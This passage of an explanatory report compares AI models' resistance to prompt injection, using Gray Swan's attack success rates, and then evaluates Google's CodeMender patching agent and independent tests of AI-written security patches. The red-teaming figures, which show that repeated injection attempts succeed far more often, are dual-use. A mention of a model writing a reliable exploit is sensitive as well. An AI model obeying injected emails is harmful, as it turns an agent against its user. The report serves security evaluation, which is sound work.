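The result is compatible with Google DeepMind's description of Gemini 2.5 as its "most secure model family to date", because that description compares Gemini 2.5 only with the company's own models, and no earlier Gemini model took part in the competition. The competition was more useful evidence for anyone choosing between companies' models, and it counted against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

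### Results for newer Gemini models

Gray Swan also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, this time including Gemini 3 Pro. They worked 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, because some of the attacks, at most 369, were included because they had already succeeded against it. Even if all of those had worked again, the remaining attacks would still have succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro about 36% of the time. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, called the change a "major robustness jump".

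However, this was a static test for Gemini 3 Pro, since nobody had adapted the attacks to it. Another Gray Swan benchmark used very strong attacks and allowed repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on one attempt and 63% within 100 attempts. Rates for competing models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, were as high as 92%. A low success rate on one attempt therefore offers little reassurance if an attacker can keep sending emails.

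A more recent Gray Swan comparison accompanied Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 16.5% for the most resistant model from any other company. Any Gemini model in that comparison therefore had an attack success rate at least eight times that of Opus 5.

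For Gemini 4, the available figures come from Google's own researchers, Kurakin and colleagues. Gemini 4 Argon resisted their adaptive attack far more often than Gemini 3.6 Flash did. Their tasks and number of attempts differed from Gray Swan's, so the two sets of results can't be used to rank Argon against Claude. The gap between the two Gemini models suggests substantial progress, though some of it may be because Argon is a more capable model than Flash.

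## CodeMender's patches and the outside evidence on AI-written fixes

A repair to source code is easier to check than a defence against prompt injection, because other software can run the repaired program and compare it with the original. CodeMender relies heavily on these checks.

### From crash report to patch

CodeMender gives Gemini Deep Think models, which reason at length before answering, tools that a human programmer would use. According to Popa and Flynn, the agent first looks for the cause of the fault. It runs the program in a debugger, which can pause the program and show what is in its memory, and searches the source code for the functions involved. It then writes a patch and runs a series of checks on it. If a check fails, the agent revises the patch and tries again. Patches that pass go to a human reviewer.

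One of their examples shows why the agent looks for the cause first. A crash report described a buffer overflow in the heap, the memory a program requests while running. The mistake was elsewhere, in code that read XML, a text format made of nested elements. A program reading XML usually keeps a stack of open elements and removes each one when it closes, but this program managed its stack incorrectly. A length check where the program crashed might have prevented the crash without fixing the stack error. CodeMender traced the problem to the stack, and its final patch changed only a few lines.

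A second example involved an object's lifetime, which is how long a program keeps a piece of data before releasing its memory. The project generated some of its C code automatically, so CodeMender had to understand the fault and also modify the generator.

The checks combine several established techniques. Static analysis examines code without running it, and dynamic analysis observes the program as it runs. Differential testing gives the old and new versions the same inputs and looks for differences in what they do. An SMT solver works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. Suppose a program has a 64-byte buffer and, through a slip, accepts a name of length $L$ whenever $L - 1 \le 64$. An overflow requires a length that passes this test but does not fit:

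$$L - 1 \le 64 \quad \text{and} \quad L > 64$$

The solver finds $L = 65$. If a patch changes the test to $L \le 64$, the solver proves that no length satisfies both conditions, so this overflow cannot happen. A fuzzer could only try many names and fail to find one that causes the overflow.

CodeMender also uses a language model to judge whether the modified code still behaves like the original. In one of Popa and Flynn's examples, the model detected that a change had altered a function's behaviour, and the agent corrected the change. This kind of check can detect problems that no test covers, but it can also be wrong.

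Outside evidence suggests that returning errors to a model helps it at least produce patches that can be applied. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) tested eight models on writing patches in a single attempt. On average, the version-control tool Git could apply only 62.5% of the patches to the code. This rose to 96.1% after the models revised their patches using Git's error messages. A patch that applies cleanly may still fail to fix the flaw, and how well CodeMender's later checks catch such failures is a harder question.

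### The libwebp annotations

CodeMender also changes code that has no reported faults. Popa and Flynn's main example is libwebp, an image library with a heap buffer overflow (CVE-2023-4863) that an attacker exploited in 2023.

In C, a pointer holds the address of some data but not its length. The agent adds annotations that state the length, and a compiler run with the option -fbounds-safety uses them to insert checks. If an array has $n$ items, numbered from 0, the program may access item $i$ only when $0 \le i < n$. *RFC*, in which the option's designers proposed it to the developers of the Clang compiler, explains that a program that fails the check will trap, or halt, before it accesses memory outside the array.

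Finding the right length can take some work. In *Add fbounds-safety annotations for bit_depths*, Arman Hasanzadeh followed one array through three functions to establish which variable recorded its size. The change's description does not mention CodeMender, but Popa and Flynn use a compiler error about the same pointer as an example, and they credit Hasanzadeh. The work may also have had a side benefit. In August 2025 Hasanzadeh noted that a function took two measurements of an image's width and silently assumed they were equal. A maintainer removed the redundant one the next day, according to libwebp's public log.

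Popa and Flynn wrote that the annotations would have made the 2023 flaw, and most other overflows in the annotated code, "unexploitable forever". SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind unveils CodeMender, an AI agent that autonomously patches software vulnerabilities* (2025) repeated the claim but left out "most". The claim is reasonable if "unexploitable" means that an attacker can't use an overflow to run code. But an attacker could still make the program halt repeatedly by sending malformed images. That would be a nuisance in a phone's messaging app, though far better than a takeover, and would matter more in a service that has to stay available.

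"Forever" also depends on how people build the library, because the checks exist only in copies compiled with the option switched on. LLVM's *Adoption Guide for -fbounds-safety* recommends adopting the option one file at a time. On 25 October 2025, nearly three weeks after the announcement, libwebp's developers had annotated some of the decoder's supporting code but were still preparing the main decoder, which reads incoming images, for annotation.

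That supporting code includes BuildHuffmanTable, the function that contained the 2023 flaw. Zern (2023), in *update to v1.1.0-8-g50f60add*, had packaged a repair for it that September, so the annotations guard against similar mistakes in future. WebP's *Add fbounds-safety annotations in huffman_utils.c/.h* leaves one pointer marked as unsafe, because the compiler could not express its limits without breaking compatibility with other software. Elsewhere in the file, the author had to assert the length by hand. The compiler trusts that length, so if it is too large, the check will let an overflow through.

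Bounds checks also slow code down. When someone asked in *Issue 622 in webp* (2023) about adding them to BuildHuffmanTable, the reply was that such code is critical to performance and often relies on checks made at a higher level. Annotating it gives up some speed for a second line of defence. Bounds checks don't help with mistakes in an object's lifetime, like the one in Popa and Flynn's other example, since a program can misuse released memory without exceeding an array's bounds.

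### The 72 accepted fixes

CodeMender's 72 accepted fixes amount to 12 a month. Some of the projects that accepted them had as many as 4.5 million lines of code. That size matters even if the patch is small, because an agent has to find the few relevant functions among all that code.

Popa and Flynn did not report the number of attempts or rejections, so the total is weak evidence of how reliable CodeMender is. A tool that succeeded 72 times in 80 attempts would be far more reliable than one that needed 800. They also did not break the fixes down by severity or compare them with patches written by people, so readers cannot tell whether the agent mostly handled dangerous flaws or easy ones.

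It is also unclear what DeepMind counted as a fix. Hasanzadeh made at least ten separate annotation changes that strengthen libwebp's code without repairing a known vulnerability. If each one counts, preventive work could make up a noticeable share of the 72 fixes.

Acceptance by a project's maintainers is normally a useful outside check, but libwebp is a Google project. James Zern, who merged many of the annotations, also appears in CodeMender's credits. Other projects on the list may be fully independent of Google, but Popa and Flynn did not publish it.

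None of the promised technical papers seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026), a November paper on using small AI models to find memory faults, still cites the original blog post as its source on CodeMender.

### From research project to Google Cloud product

By the time Google Cloud opened its preview of CodeMender in July 2026, the agent had gained a step between finding a flaw and fixing it. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel explain that it now writes an attack and runs it in an isolated environment the customer controls. If the attack works, the flaw is real and worth fixing first. The same attack can also test the patch, although a patch that blocks it may leave another route open.

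The people who approve the patches have also changed, from Google's researchers to the customer's developers. These developers know their own code better, but many will have less experience with security flaws, so the record of the 72 fixes may not hold under their review. The announcement quotes satisfied staff at Salesforce, Robinhood and Palo Alto Networks but gives no success rates. Google Cloud's documentation, *CodeMender overview*, states that the company does not publish formal evaluations for individual programming languages.

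Google released a specialised model alongside the preview but restricted it to governments and trusted partners. In *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Popa and Flynn (2026) explained that a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. They reported that in two hours it found several serious flaws in Google's own systems and wrote a fully reliable attack on a production service. Most of their measurements are of how well the model finds flaws. Given the same number of runs on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, it found 55 distinct confirmed problems, against 47 for the standard Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. They gave no comparable figures for patches.

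Figures for patching came with Gemini 4 in October. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that Argon scored 68% on CWE-bench, the company Collinear's test of fixing security flaws. Gemini 4 Carbon reached 71% later that month. In results published by Google DeepMind, GPT-6 Astra scored 68% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67%, so the leading models are close together and all fail roughly three tasks in ten. *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Google's Chrome team found Carbon more than ten times better at producing high-quality fixes than another laboratory's large model. That comparison is hard to use without the other model's name or success rate, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time is ten times better than one that succeeds 0.5% of the time.

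These scores are for the models alone, and CodeMender adds tools and checks that could raise them. But Google tested Carbon without its guardrails. If the guardrails in the standard versions of Argon and Carbon block a request to write or test an attack, CodeMender sends it to a smaller Flash model, so ordinary customers may get weaker results at that stage than the published scores suggest.

Google's preventive work has also gone beyond annotation. Zorz reports that Argon agents replaced 32,000 lines of a video decoder with Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, and that the new version produces identical video. Other agents are converting more than 800,000 lines of an operating-system kernel, which Google is still auditing and testing.

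### Independent tests of AI-written patches

The most detailed outside test of AI patching in 2026 covered Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5, but not CodeMender or any Gemini model. Mierczuk and colleagues ran it at 1Password, a company that sells password-management and other security products, and the study launched the company's new research group. They tested the models on six serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, Chrome and Google's Gemini CLI. The vulnerabilities became public between March and May 2026, too recently for the models to have learned the answers in training. Fixing each one required changes in several places.

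The researchers tested each model in three setups: with one attempt, with a validator to check its work against, and with freedom to explore. For each vulnerability, they used nine versions of the instructions that differed in style and accuracy, and some gave the wrong cause. They ran every combination 20 times, so each model produced 540 patches per vulnerability, for 6,480 in all. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the real fix.

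1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the rest:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the models had only correct information and fell to 15% when the information about the cause or the remedy was wrong. This supports CodeMender's effort to establish the cause for itself, but accurate information alone did not make these models reliable.

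Many patches blocked the route used in the example attack but missed a parallel route to the same flaw. Others rejected valid input as well as malicious input. More than a third of the patches that did fix the flaw were fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, an attacker could send text to a component that would execute it as code. Both models often tried to neutralise particular characters in the text instead of replacing the component with a restricted one, which was the sound fix. This is the same mistake as adding a length check where a program crashes while leaving the XML stack broken.

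The exact percentages should be treated with caution because the two models also graded the patches. flyingpenguin's hostile but detailed critique, *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), cites figures from the researchers' own paper. The automated grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. In the Linux case, 248 patches reintroduced an off-by-one error (a limit wrong by one), and the graders noticed 24 of them. If they scored all the other 224 as clean, correcting the mistake would lower the overall rate of clean fixes from 26% to about 22%. The graders also passed many Chrome patches that had only moved the flaw, so the headline figure may overstate the models' performance.

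The Linux error is relevant to CodeMender, which also relies partly on a language model's judgement, but the two cases differ. 1Password's graders used the kernel maintainers' first repair as their reference answer, and that repair contained the same off-by-one error. CodeMender's judge compares the new code with the old, and it works alongside tests and fuzzing that might expose such a mistake. The Linux result is still a good reason to publish the judge's error rate.

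It also shows that people get these repairs wrong. The study did not have human programmers work on the same six flaws, so it cannot establish that the models did worse than experts would have. 1Password has since acknowledged criticism that its default settings and cost limits may have held the models back.

Results varied widely in other tests. The blogger giovannigatti (2026) gave five models 20 real vulnerabilities, and the best model fixed half of them after he corrected five tests that had rejected valid repairs. The corrections raised every model's score by three to seven percentage points, so faulty grading can also make models look worse than they are. In *BountyBench* (2025), an OpenAI coding agent succeeded on 90% of patching tasks. Another agent, built on Claude 3.7, wrote 34 patches that stopped attacks, but only 24 of them kept the software working properly.

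The difficulty of the flaws and the agents' tools probably explain much of the spread. *BountyBench* attributes part of the OpenAI agent's success to its structured way of editing files, which supports Google's view that the software around a model matters. A fair test would compare CodeMender with a plain Gemini model on the same flaws and have experts examine both sets of patches.

### Maintainers' responses

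Few open-source maintainers or independent researchers have commented publicly on CodeMender. SiliconANGLE's launch coverage repeated Google's account and quoted no outside expert. The most relevant reaction comes from a dispute over Big Sleep, a Google system that finds vulnerabilities.

In late 2025 Big Sleep reported a flaw in FFmpeg, a largely volunteer-run project whose code plays video in most browsers and streaming services. The flaw was in a decoder for a format used by a 1995 *Star Wars* game. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, it affected the game's first 10 to 20 frames. FFmpeg's developers objected that one of the world's richest companies was using AI to find flaws in volunteers' code and leaving the volunteers to fix them.

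Google's disclosure rules added to the pressure. TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* says the company announces a discovery within a week and starts a 90-day countdown whether or not a patch is ready. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard defended the practice, arguing that information about vulnerabilities is a public good even if it makes more work for maintainers. He has a point about obscure code, since an attacker may be able to send a victim a file in a format that hardly anyone uses, but that does not answer the complaint about who should do the repairs.

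CodeMender, which Google had already announced, is designed to supply the missing repairs. FFmpeg's later dealings with Anthropic suggest that maintainers would welcome such patches if they were good enough. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in April 2026 FFmpeg thanked Anthropic for working patches from its Claude Mythos Preview model. The patches fixed a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.
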